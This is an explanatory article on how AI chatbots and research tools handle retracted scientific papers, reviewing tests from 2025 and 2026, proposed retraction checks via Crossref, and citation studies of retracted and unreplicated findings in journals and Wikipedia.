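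The chatbots wrongly labelled only about 4.5% of the papers by the other Boldts as retracted. They may have associated Joachim Boldt with retractions without having learned which of his papers had been retracted. The article doesn't make clear whether the chatbots could search the web, so some of their mistakes may not be failures of memory. When the researchers repeated the test with seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers had changed to vague warnings that a paper was "worth double-checking".

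A reader learns even less from a verdict of "not retracted". By Thelwall's figures, it lowers the chance that a paper is retracted only from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.85 in 1,000.

### Newer tests and larger models

A more recent study reports far better results than Thelwall's, but the chatbots probably didn't rely on memory alone. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked chatbots which study had reached each one. ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) noted the retraction in about half of its answers, Grok 3 in about a third and DeepSeek-V3 in none. No chatbot described any of 20 sound papers as retracted.

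The researchers don't say whether web search was on. ChatGPT was very likely searching, since most of these papers were much more obscure than Thelwall's and it supplied links in some of its answers about sound papers. DeepSeek's answers look more like they came from memory. It identified a retracted paper only once and invented references in 82 of its 93 answers. It had almost no opportunity to mention a retraction, so its score of zero is little evidence of whether it had learned of them.

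No published study appears to have tested a leading model from 2026 on retractions without search. In October 2026, *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* still relied on Thelwall's two studies to describe how models deal with retracted papers. Larger models would probably do better. GPT-4.1, for instance, named the right journal for 57% of the highly cited papers, and GPT-4o mini for 33%. Reasoning before answering may also help, as it did with the Wikipedia facts, though DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, recognised the fewest retractions of the three.

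A model would still need to search for retractions made since its knowledge cutoff. Even ChatGPT 5, the best of the nine tools that Labenbacher and colleagues tested, answered all five questions correctly for only 8 of 15 retracted articles.

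## Chatbots and research tools that cite retracted papers

A tool that can search can look up whether a paper has been retracted, even if its model didn't learn this in training. In tests from 2025, chatbots and research tools still often cited retracted papers, and the research tools rarely gave a warning. In many cases the model may never have received information about the retraction, which is easier to fix than a gap in what it learned.

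### How a retraction notice gets lost

Most research tools search their own database of paper records, copied from publishers and other suppliers, and a language model writes the answer from the best matches. A retraction notice can go missing at several points in this process.

Sometimes the index has little or no retraction data. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a June 2025 test in which the magazine asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus, which answers scientific questions from journal articles, cited 18 of the 21 without a warning. Its cofounder, Christian Salem, said the company had lacked good retraction data until recently. Consensus then began combining data from publishers, data suppliers, its own web searches and Retraction Watch. When the magazine repeated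 the test in August, Consensus cited only five of the papers. Missing data probably explain most of the failures in June, though the tool may also have changed in other ways between the tests.

A tool can also keep a copy of a paper from before it was retracted. The library of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, tested three tools on a breast cancer study that a journal had retracted on 12 May 2025. According to MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, the publisher's website and the medical database PubMed both showed a large red warning. SciSpace, a research tool that lets users chat about an article, supplied a PDF with no retraction notice, probably because it had saved the file before the retraction. When the librarians asked SciSpace's chat whether the article had been retracted, it replied that the paper did not discuss this. A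 tool that relies on the original text will miss a retraction, because the text was written before it happened.

A tool may leave out the retraction even when it has an up-to-date copy of the paper. Elicit, another tool in the library's test, had a version with the word "RETRACTED" throughout the text and stamped across every page of the PDF, but its summary did not mention the retraction. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, found that scite's ordinary search results marked a paper as retracted, while its AI assistant summarised the same paper without a warning. Consensus also gave the cancer librarians no warning, though it linked to the publisher's page, which showed one.

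Users can bypass the index by uploading a PDF. Someone who downloaded an article years ago may have a copy from before the retraction, which won't be updated. Many PDFs have a "Check for updates" button that links to the current record, but Tay points out that few readers click it and that a tool that only extracts the text won't. As described earlier, he found that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no warning even about a PDF with a large retraction stamp. Google's NotebookLM, which answers only from documents the user supplies, also gave no warning.

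### Famous and obscure retractions

Tay's tests also suggest that tools are much better at flagging retractions that other people have written about. He first took a 2020 *Nature Communications* paper on mentoring junior scientists, whose retraction had prompted a great deal of discussion, turned its title into a question and gave it to at least eight tools. He then repeated the test with another 2020 paper, which its journal quietly retracted in 2021 after a reader spotted errors in the analysis. Retraction Watch had written one post about that retraction, a comment on the review site PubPeer linked to the post, and no other journal article mentioned it.

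Ai2 ScholarQA, a research tool from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described both the criticisms and the retraction of the mentoring paper, but summarised the obscure paper without mentioning its retraction. Tay suspects that the tool's information about the mentoring paper's retraction came from later articles that cited the paper. If few later articles discuss the retractions of the 21 imaging papers in MIT Technology Review's test, this would also explain why the tool cited 17 of them without a warning.

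The "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which search the web at length before answering, flagged both papers. They found the Retraction Watch post about the obscure one, but most retractions never get such a post. A paper with no coverage would have been a harder test, because the tools would have had to find the retraction notice on the journal's website.

Three other tools were difficult to test on the obscure paper because they rarely retrieved it. SciSpace returned it only after Tay filtered the results by year and journal, scite's assistant used it only when he forced it to, and Elicit never found it. Tay guesses that some of these tools rank retracted papers lower, but that a paper with many citations can still rise to the top. The mentoring paper had more than 40 citations. If he is right, the lower ranking is least effective against the most influential retracted papers.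 Elicit may instead have missed the obscure paper because it wasn't in its index.

### How often the tools give a warning

The 21 imaging papers came from a study by Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and his colleagues. They asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on each paper. According to MIT Technology Review, its answers referenced retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. (Labenbacher and colleagues describe the same study as finding unacknowledged use of retracted papers in over 70% of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with five cases out of 21.)

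Of the same retracted papers, Elicit cited five, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18. Each question was based on a retracted paper, so a good search engine should find that paper, and citing it is a mistake only if the answer gives no warning. ChatGPT advised caution in three of its five cases. The four research tools cited retracted papers 51 times in total and never mentioned a retraction.

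The later stem cell study from Gu's group, by Yao and colleagues, allows the same calculation with more papers. ChatGPT based 74 of its 93 answers on retracted papers and noted the retraction in 46 of those 74, or 62%. For Grok 3, the study's table gives 32 out of 69, or 46%, but its text gives the total as 53, which would raise the share to 60%. So when these chatbots found a retracted paper in 2025, they warned the user roughly half the time. When ChatGPT mentioned a retraction, it also explained the reason and told the user to treat the data with caution.

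### Nine free tools compared

Labenbacher and colleagues, at the Medical University of Graz, ran the broadest comparison. Between June and September 2025, they asked the free versions of nine tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles, and asked every question twice. Ten of the articles were the most cited retracted papers on Retraction Watch's list, including Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on autism and a 2020 study of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. The other five were the articles retracted closest to 23 May 2025.

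| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct (of 15) | Articles included in a topic overview without a warning (of 15) | Questions rated differently when repeated (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
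| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The first two questions asked for an overview of a topic and a list of articles. Their results matter most to ordinary users, who ask about a subject without suspecting that any particular paper is unsound. Across the nine tools, the retracted article appeared without a warning in 43 of 135 cases (32%). The rate was 26% for the six general chatbots and 44% for the three research tools.

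The research tools' zeros are therefore a little misleading. ScienceOS and Consensus did as well on overviews as Claude and Perplexity. For nine of the 15 articles, each of these two research tools made no mistake until the later questions, which asked about a named paper. A tool built to answer from the contents of papers may be unable to report whether a journal has retracted one, as SciSpace was in the cancer library's test. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of the research tools search databases that are rarely updated. Whatever the cause, a researcher who asks for a summary needs the retraction warning just as much.

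A tool also gets credit for an overview if it fails to find the retracted paper. In the comparison group of unretracted articles, the tools found the right one in up to 90% of cases, but the researchers added this group later and used newer versions of the tools. It is therefore unclear how often a tool in the original test left out a paper because it was retracted. Microsoft Copilot had the fewest unflagged papers and also the fewest perfect scores among the chatbots, so its low count may be due more to which papers it found than to any check for retractions.

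An answer that called a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" counted as wrong if it did not say that the journal had retracted the paper. This strict rule is reasonable, since plenty of sound papers are controversial, but a more lenient one would have produced higher scores. At least one of the articles is also a doubtful test. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a trial of the Mediterranean diet in 2018 because of problems with how participants had been assigned to groups, and published a corrected version with much the same result. A tool that recommends the trial may be relying on the corrected version.

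Fifteen articles are too few to rank the tools. Even if they were a random sample, ChatGPT 5's score of 8 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 75%, so its lead over Claude doesn't show that it is better. The sample is also unrepresentative, since ten of the articles are among the most notorious papers in science and 13 are medical. ChatGPT may have had a small advantage because the researchers used ChatGPT 4 to choose the search keywords. The gap between the chatbots and the research tools is too large to be luck, but it applies to free versions from mid-2025. Claude was version 3.5, and the test may have been run before Consensus improved its retraction data.

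### Two examples from October 2026

The most recent published evidence is the two ChatGPT answers in McIntosh and Agrawal's article. In both cases, the user had asked for trustworthy research. ChatGPT described the retracted soy study as peer-reviewed and recommended the retracted TIGIT paper as the "one authoritative citation" to use. The soy study had been retracted more than nine years earlier and the TIGIT paper more than two years earlier, so both retractions were old enough for a search to find.

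McIntosh and Agrawal don't say which model gave these two answers, whether it searched the web, or how many questions they tried before finding them. The answers show that the failure still happens, but not how often.

No one appears to have repeated the 2025 tests on leading models from late 2026. A new test should include unretracted papers and record what each search returned, so that researchers can tell whether a retraction notice was missing from the results or the model ignored it. It could also follow Chauhan's proposal to penalise a system when it cites retracted work as support without a warning, so that a tool would not be penalised for discussing a retracted paper and explaining what was wrong with it.

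### Checking every citation

The simplest remedy is for ordinary software to check the reference list after the model has written its answer. Nearly every recent journal article has a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers usually register with Crossref. Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch Database in September 2023 and made it public. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch*, staff at the blog of the same name update the data every working day. Crossref has also added these retractions to its free article lookup service for software, so a tool needs only the DOI to check whether the database lists a retraction.

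Some research tools already check that the papers they cite exist. After testing 100 references in 2026, Tay reported that tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit almost never cite made-up papers, because they retrieve real ones and use code to verify each citation. This check doesn't show whether a paper has been retracted, but a retraction lookup could be part of the same step.

The lookup happens after the model writes the answer, so it works even if the index was out of date, the stored PDF had no notice, or the model ignored the label. It should have caught both of McIntosh and Agrawal's examples. It works as well for obscure papers as for famous ones, as long as the retraction is on the list.

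No list of retractions is complete. When Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch database, publishers had reported about 14,000 retractions to Crossref and Retraction Watch had recorded 43,000, according to EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023). Together they covered about 50,000. A tool using only the publishers' reports would have missed around 36,000 of these, and one using only Retraction Watch around 7,000. Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, told MIT Technology Review that he avoids calling the database comprehensive because accurate records have to be compiled by hand and nobody has the resources to cover everything.

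*Retracted articles* (2026), a user's post on the support forum for the reference manager Zotero, describes a paper that its publisher had marked as retracted at Crossref on 1 December 2025. Zotero still showed no warning about four months later, apparently because it checked only the Retraction Watch data. A tool that also checked Crossref would have detected the retraction.

Coverage of older retractions is now very good. Gracia looked up 397 papers from the Retraction Watch Database in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, and found 392 of them (99%) marked as retracted. All had been retracted at least two years earlier, so this doesn't show how quickly OpenAlex records new retractions. It also doesn't show whether OpenAlex has the ones that Retraction Watch missed.

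A good source of retraction data helps only if the tool uses it properly. Elicit told MIT Technology Review that it removes papers that OpenAlex marks as retracted, yet it had cited five of the 21 imaging papers in June. If OpenAlex had marked 99% of them, a working filter would probably have let through at most one. Elicit may have added the filter after the test or used an old copy of the data, or the papers may have been retracted too recently for the filter to catch them. The company said it was still gathering other sources of retractions.

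Crossref warns that its data on corrections and expressions of concern are less complete than its data on retractions. A tool could therefore miss the expression of concern about the *Science* article on chatbots and conspiracy theories, even if it checked every citation. A tool could also miss a retraction if it finds a copy of the manuscript on a preprint server or personal website, because the copy may have no DOI to look up, or a different DOI with no retraction attached.

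### Removing retracted papers or labelling them

Once a tool has identified a retracted paper, it can leave it out or include it with a warning. Tay recommends that research tools leave such papers out by default, and he reports that Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant do this. Leaving a paper out avoids the risk that a warning won't affect the model's answer.

Deleting retracted papers from a tool's index doesn't help people who want to know about those papers. A parent who has heard of Wakefield's study and asks about it needs to be told that *The Lancet* retracted it. With the paper deleted, the tool may find nothing, or the model may describe the study from what it learned in training. A researcher who has already cited a retracted paper gets no warning, since the tool only recommends other papers. EBSCO, which runs databases for libraries, keeps retracted papers and labels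 them, partly because the reasons for a retraction can help other researchers avoid the same mistakes.

Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that research tools should either exclude retracted papers or label them clearly, while general chatbots should usually include them with a warning. A warning is clearly better for the parent's question. A doctor who wants the best evidence on a drug loses very little if the tool leaves out a trial with falsified data.

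A label works only if it reaches the user, and giving it to the model doesn't guarantee that. In Gracia's test with European Union laws, the smallest model, Mistral 7B, chose the corrected text only 65% of the time even when it was labelled. Elicit's summary of the breast cancer paper, an example closer to ordinary use, omitted the warning even though the word "RETRACTED" appeared throughout the paper.

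Tay's solution is to have ordinary code add the word "retracted" beside the citation and to give the model the retraction notice so it can explain what happened. The explanation matters because some retractions, such as the TIGIT paper's, cast doubt on a finding, while others, such as the soy paper's, don't. Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science, says it now shows users the reasons Retraction Watch has recorded alongside its own retraction flags.

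An answer can mislead readers even if it labels a citation as retracted. If a chatbot writes three paragraphs recommending a treatment based on one trial, readers can't tell from a small "retracted" after the reference whether the recommendation still holds. The tool would have to rewrite the answer without relying on the trial. Checking the papers for retractions before the model writes avoids this problem, but a second check at the end is worthwhile because the model may add references it learned in training.

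Uploaded files need a separate check. Tay suggests that the tool find the DOI in the PDF, look it up and warn the user if the paper has been retracted, whether or not the file has a retraction stamp. This would work for most recent journal articles. But if an old scan or an author's manuscript has no DOI, the tool would have to search by title and could confuse the paper with a corrected version.

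It is hard to know how many tools now detect or remove retracted papers. Apart from Consensus and Elicit, the companies that MIT Technology Review contacted in 2025 offered little. The Allen Institute said its tool did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers, Perplexity said it never claimed to be completely accurate, and OpenAI did not comment on the results for ChatGPT. These statements are more than a year old, and the products have since changed. Only Consensus's claim comes with a before-and-after test, in which the improved version still cited five of 21 retracted papers.

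### Asking a chatbot to check the references

Users can't add a retraction lookup to a chatbot themselves, but they can paste in a list of references and ask which ones have been retracted. Mike Thelwall told Retraction Watch that a conscientious author might do this to save time. Metze and colleagues tested this approach with the list of papers by Boldt and his namesakes, and it worked badly.

Suppose an author has a list of 50 references, one of which has been retracted. At the average rates in that study, the author would be more likely to miss the retracted paper than to find it, and would get about two false alarms. An ordinary list may produce fewer false alarms, because this estimate uses the error rate for researchers who shared Joachim Boldt's surname and initial. Metze considers the vaguer warnings that some chatbots gave in the repeat test useless in practice. An author who has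 to verify every uncertain case might as well look up the whole list.

A chatbot that opens the publisher's page for each reference should do much better. Thelwall concludes that language models have little ability to recognise retractions, but he makes an exception for models that check online. The user has to make sure that the chatbot has checked each paper and isn't answering from memory. Looking up the DOIs directly is more reliable and needs no language model.

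None of these checks catches a retracted claim that reaches the answer through another paper. If a chatbot cites a review article that relied on a retracted trial, the review may be in good standing and pass the lookup, so the tool would also have to check the review's references. The Feet of Clay detector, software that Tay mentions, can identify published articles that cite retracted work. But some of those articles cite a retracted paper to criticise it, and others mention it only in passing. Someone still has to read the article to find out whether its conclusions depend on the retracted work.

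## Why original claims outnumber their refutations in print

An author who cites a paper before its retraction can't mention the retraction. McIntosh and Agrawal count 94 citations of the retracted soy paper that ChatGPT recommended, of which 19 came after the retraction. For the TIGIT paper the figures are 529 and 60. Even if every later author had mentioned the retraction, the shares of citing papers that did so would be only

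19/94 ≈ 20% and 60/529 ≈ 11%.

The real shares are probably far lower, because authors who cite a retracted paper seldom mention that it was retracted.

### Retracted papers in the journals

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, searched about two million open-access articles for passages citing any of the 7,813 papers that PubMed listed as retracted in August 2020. They found 48,134 passages, 13,252 of them in articles published after the year of the retraction. They left the retraction year out of the second count because many of that year's articles would have been finished before the retraction was announced. They then searched in and near the 13,252 later passages for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn", or for a citation of the retraction notice, and checked the matches by hand.

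Only 722 of the 13,252 passages, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. The search could have missed some unusual wording, but it would have had to miss a great many acknowledgements to raise that share much. At a rate of 5.4%, about one of the 19 later citations of the soy paper would mention its retraction, as would about three of the 60 for the TIGIT paper. Three out of 529 is 0.6%, compared with 1.5% across all the passages that Hsiao and Schneider found, from before and after the retractions.

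Most authors who still cite retracted work seem to treat it as sound. *Post retraction citations in context* (Bar-Ilan and Halevi, 2017) examined 238 documents that cited retracted articles and found that the vast majority cited them positively. This was true even of some articles that journals had retracted for fabricated data.

Retraction reduces new citations. Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, summarise two earlier studies that compared retracted biomedical papers with similar papers in good standing. The retracted papers received 65% and 69% fewer citations a year. If a paper would have gained 100 more citations, retraction leaves it with 31 to 35, and at Hsiao and Schneider's rate about two of those mention the retraction. Retraction mainly reduces how many authors repeat the claim. Very few correct it, and the older citations stay in print.

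*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* appears to contradict this, since about 30% of the retracted articles in that review that had any citations gained more after retraction than before. But journals often retract papers early, and in Hsiao and Schneider's data at least half of retractions came within three years of publication. A paper retracted in its second year can get most of its citations afterwards and still get far fewer than it would have without the retraction, so the comparison with similar papers is the better test.

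### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

Anyone can correct a Wikipedia page at any time, so Wikipedia ought to do better than journals. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers through the revision histories of 900 English-language pages in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*. In 336 cases, the editor who added the citation also mentioned the retraction in the text. The other 845 needed correcting, either because the journal retracted the paper after it was cited (608) or because an editor cited an already retracted paper without a warning (237).

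By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of the 845 citations and added a warning to the text for 103. The remaining 278, or 33%, were uncorrected. The median time to correction was 3.7 years, counted from when the paper was both retracted and cited on the page. Shi and colleagues did not count warnings that appear only in the reference list, where an automated program called RetractionBot puts them, so a reader who checks the references would find warnings for some of the citations that the study counts as uncorrected.

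In total, 439 citations (37%) carried a warning, 336 from the start and 103 only later. That is much higher than the 5.4% in biomedical journals, though some of these pages probably cite the paper because its retraction was news. When editors corrected a citation, they deleted it about four times out of five. Deletion is often right, but it leaves no statement on the page that the claim was withdrawn.

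Papers that other researchers had cited heavily took longer to correct. Shi and colleagues suggest that editors may be reluctant to challenge a source that looks authoritative. Corrections came faster for papers that drew a lot of attention on Twitter, and after RetractionBot had flagged the citation. These are only associations, but they are consistent with editors correcting problems that someone has pointed out to them.

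### Citations after a failed replication

A failed replication has much less effect on citations than a retraction. Ego depletion is one of the best-documented examples because Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) included it in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*. They studied four psychological findings that large multi-laboratory replications had contradicted, and read the articles citing the original papers to see whether each citation supported the finding.

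The 1998 paper by Baumeister's team received 191 citations in 2015 and 199 in 2019, although the 23-laboratory replication found almost no effect in 2016. In a random sample of the citing articles, 79% cited the paper favourably before the replication and 77% did afterwards. Unfavourable citations did not exceed 7% in any later year. Only 20% of the citing articles in 2017 also cited the replication, and 18% did in 2019.

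Citation patterns changed more for facial feedback, the claim that people's expressions influence their feelings. Favourable citations of the original study fell from 88% to 78% of the total, and the share of citing articles that also cited the replication rose from 13% to 41%.

An author can have good reason to cite the original favourably after a failed replication. Baumeister and Vohs had a serious objection to the 2016 replication, and an author who shared it could go on citing the original, but ought to mention the replication and explain the objection. Across the four findings, Hardwicke and colleagues found 60 favourable citations of the original in articles that also cited the replication. About half came with a defence of the original, usually that the replication had used a different method or that the effect depends on conditions. Some authors who left out the replication may have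 discussed other criticism of ego depletion, which this count would miss.

In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, von Hippel (2022) tracked citations of 98 psychology articles from 2008 that a large collaboration, the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, had tried to replicate, with results published in 2015. A failed replication reduced citations of the original by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication.

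That 3% may be unusually low. The project reported its replications together and emphasized the overall failure rate, so some researchers may not have noticed that a particular study had failed, as Arslan (2019) suggests in *Revised*. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) also found little sign that citations responded, but it used 95 replications from the same project, so it adds little independent evidence.

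In economics, Coupé and Reed tried to match 204 replicated studies, a little over half of which had been contradicted, with unreplicated papers that had nearly the same number of citations in each year before the replication appeared. Among the studies they could match, those with negative replications were not cited less than their matches afterwards. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, by Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, examined replications published as comments in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal. Other researchers hardly cited the comments, and citations of the original papers did not fall even when a comment had found substantial problems. However, the original authors had replied to 37 of the 56 comments, and the two sides often disagreed about whether the original result survived, so a reader could have found the reply more convincing.

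The best evidence that failed replications reduce citations comes from Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*. They compared citations to 228 papers before and after each failed to replicate, a larger sample of failures than in the earlier psychology studies. They estimated that the failure was associated with a 14% decline, from about 24 citations a year to 21, and that the gap widened with time. Studies with only a few years of data after the failure could therefore have missed part of the effect.

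Clark and colleagues had no comparison group of papers that replicated, so they can't separate the effect of a failed replication from that of growing doubts about older psychology in general. Even if the failed replications caused the whole decline, the papers kept 86% of their expected citations, whereas retracted papers keep about a third.

### Whether failed findings attract more citations than sound ones

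The stronger claim that findings that fail to replicate get more citations than findings that hold up is often repeated. It comes from *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021), which compared citations to 80 papers from three replication projects, covering psychology, economics, and social science in *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. The gap existed before the replications appeared and did not change significantly afterwards.

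They also read a large sample of the later articles that cited the failed papers, and only 12% acknowledged that the finding had failed to replicate. This measure is looser than von Hippel's, because an article could count as acknowledging the failure without citing the project's own replication.

A blog post also titled *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024) criticises the press release for stating that the failed papers "are cited 153 times more". The figure is a difference in citation counts, not a ratio. The paper makes the same mistake with its yearly figure. In a letter quoted in the post, Carol Ting objects to sorting the papers into two groups by whether the replication's p-value was below 0.05, which seems to treat every failed replication as proof of a false positive.

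One reader of the post objected that if researchers choose to replicate findings that are both famous and implausible, famous findings will fail to replicate more often in the sample, even if fame and failure are unrelated in the literature as a whole. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had anticipated this. They used these three projects because each had objective rules for selecting studies, and they left out projects whose organisers had picked the studies themselves. That answers much of the objection, though the rules still limited the sample to prominent journals.

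More seriously, the pattern doesn't appear reliably in other data. When Arslan compared citations of the studies in the 2015 psychology project, those that replicated and those that failed had almost the same average. The estimate was imprecise, and the studies that replicated could have had anywhere from about a third fewer citations to about half more. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* reports that citation counts did not predict replication among 190 studies that had been tested for it. The data were about 75 times as likely if there was no relationship as if there was one.

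Findings that fail to replicate probably attract about as many citations as findings that hold up. That is enough for the original claims to appear in print far more often than their refutations.

### Causes of the imbalance

The simplest cause is that the original has had more time to collect citations. By the end of 2019, Baumeister's 1998 paper had 1,974 citations and the 2016 replication had 258, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1. But the replication had been out for only about three and a half years. It had averaged 74 citations a year, while the original was receiving just under 200, so the ratio of new citations was less than 3 to 1. Much of the gap in the totals comes from the 18 years in which there was no large replication to cite. The soy paper was in print for 15 years before its retraction, and the TIGIT paper for nine. Most findings in the behavioural sciences have no refutation at all,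 because replications are so rare, as *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting* notes.

Novelty is probably at least part of the reason an original keeps attracting more new citations than its replication, which the head start doesn't explain. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy point out that experts who bet on the replications were good at predicting which findings would fail. Reviewers may have had similar doubts and accepted the papers anyway because the results were interesting, though the two economists had no way to test this. A reader of the blog post offered a simpler explanation that doesn't require reviewers to be lenient: a surprising result is more likely to be a fluke and also more likely to get attention. Under either explanation, a replication starts with less appeal because it addresses a question that somebody has already answered.

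Textbooks and talks then spread the original claim to a much larger audience. *Psychology, replication & beyond* quotes the psychologist Roger Giner-Sorolla's complaint that textbooks, press reports and reviews often rely on one influential article instead of waiting for independent replications. A printed textbook can't change until the next edition, and old copies stay in use. A recorded talk usually stays unchanged. Cuddy's TED talk had millions of views by the year Ranehill's replication appeared.

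Researchers also pick up citations from one another. Von Hippel, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Methods*, compares nonreplicable findings to the Kong Mountains, which mapmakers copied from one map to the next for decades before explorers established that they did not exist. Search engines make this worse. Google Scholar tends to rank papers with many citations higher, so someone searching for ego depletion is likely to see the original paper before the replication and cite the original, which raises its ranking slightly.

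A claim can spread through articles that don't cite the paper it came from. Hsiao and Schneider describe a study that followed one retracted paper through two generations of citations. After the retraction, 35 articles described its methods or results, and another 161 articles cited those 35. Twenty-three of the 161 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. The researchers who wrote them may never have seen the original paper, let alone its retraction notice.

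A retraction notice is easy to miss because it is published separately from the original paper. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) reports three experiments on how people respond to a critical failed replication. Belief in the original finding fell much more when the replication appeared in the same journal as the original, and when the original authors accepted that they had been wrong. The failed 2016 replication of ego depletion appeared in a different journal from Baumeister's 1998 paper, and he still defends the effect.

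Retracted papers are supposed to carry a label, but publishers don't always add one. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* reports that only 98 of 120 sampled papers had a clear label on at least one public version. An author who downloads an unlabelled copy has no reason to look for a notice.

Finally, an author who cites a false finding in an introduction seldom faces consequences for the mistake. Von Hippel, in *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, contrasts this with an episode from 1900, when the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald asked the German company BASF to pay a million marks for his process for making ammonia from air. BASF had a junior chemist, Carl Bosch, repeat the experiment. Bosch found that the small amount of ammonia came from contaminated iron, and Ostwald withdrew his patent application. Von Hippel argues that fields correct themselves faster when somebody needs the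 result to work.

The Wikipedia data support this only in part. The median time to correct a citation was about seven months in the physical sciences and two years in the social sciences, as he would predict. But it was five years in the health sciences, where false findings have obvious practical consequences. Medical treatments may fit the argument poorly because a doctor can't easily tell from a few patients that a drug doesn't work.

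### Famous failures

The averages hide large differences between obscure and notorious cases. The table shows how often later authors mentioned the problem. The rows use different measures, so small differences between them mean little.

| Original work | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 98 psychology articles replicated in 2015 (von Hippel) | Citing articles that also cited the replication | under 3% |
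| Retracted biomedical papers (Hsiao and Schneider) | Later passages that acknowledged the retraction | 5.4% |
| Failed papers from three replication projects (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy) | Later citations that acknowledged a failed replication | 12% |
| Ego depletion (Hardwicke and colleagues) | Articles from 2019 that also cited the replication | 18% |
| Facial feedback (Hardwicke and colleagues) | Articles from 2019 that also cited the replication | 41% |
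| Wakefield's paper on vaccines and autism (earlier study listed by Hsiao and Schneider) | Citations from 2011 to 2018 that acknowledged the retraction | 72% |

*The Lancet* fully retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010, after years of news coverage, and authors who cite it now are often writing about the scandal. Hsiao and Schneider also list a study that found 47.5% of citations to two retracted COVID-19 papers acknowledged the retraction. When a retraction is this famous, a reader who follows the later citations has a good chance of learning about it.

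Criticism of power posing is probably better known than criticism of the average finding that failed to replicate. News outlets covered the dispute, one of the original authors publicly gave up on the effect, and Cuddy's own recent writing is largely a reply to critics, so anyone who reads much about power posing is likely to come across the criticism. However, nobody appears to have counted the articles on each side, so it is unclear whether those disputing the original claims now match the number published in support over a decade.

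Criticism may also have reduced new work on social priming. In *Does Science Self-Correct?*, Clancy cites a *Nature* report that such research declined rapidly after the failed replications, though he calls the evidence anecdotal.

Individual failed replications can stay obscure even when general criticism of a field is famous. According to *Confounds in “Failed” Replications*, the 2015 psychology project received nearly 3,000 citations in three years, more than Baumeister's paper had collected in 21, yet hardly any authors who cited the individual studies mentioned it. Corrections of replications seem to be overlooked in much the same way as the replications themselves. The article describes several of the project's failed replications that turned out to have faulty data. The original authors wrote responses explaining the faults, but these did not change the recorded results.

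Counting citations of the original also misses criticism in articles that don't cite it. Of the 258 articles that cited the 2016 ego depletion replication, 122 did not cite Baumeister's 1998 paper. Citation counts also give a passing mention in an introduction the same weight as a 20-page critique. When a finding is famous for failing to replicate, critical articles may make up a larger share of the words in print than of the citations.

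## Whether the imbalance in print explains the models' answers

The usual explanation for why models repeat overturned findings is that far more text affirms those findings than reports their failure. The full argument has four premises:

1. Published text affirms the original findings more often than it reports their failure.
2. The training corpus keeps roughly that proportion.
3. A model asserts what its corpus asserts most often.
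4. Post-training does not undo this.

The citation studies support the first premise well, apart from a few notorious cases such as Wakefield's paper. The other three premises concern language models and their training data, and the evidence for them is much weaker.

### What reaches the training corpus

Most of a training corpus comes from web pages that developers filter for quality, so it does not match the scientific literature. Criticism of a famous finding could therefore make up a larger share of the corpus than of the journals, or a smaller share if popular articles about the original study are common enough.

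Few developers publish their training corpora, but the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence does so for its OLMo models. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched the OLMo 2 corpus for the titles of medical reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that weighs all the studies on a question and often updates its conclusions. The corpus generally mentioned older reviews more often. Original papers have likewise had longer than their replications to gather citations, but this search found the advantage of age in text that a model learned from. The count is rough because it covers titles, not conclusions, and an updated Cochrane review often keeps its old title.

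Filtering might still change which side has the majority. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined this for politics, using text sampled from the corpora of three families of models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia). Other language models classified the text's position on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. On each issue, opinion leaned the same way in every corpus, although the size of the lean varied. If filters treat science similarly, the majority view would still be the majority view after filtering.

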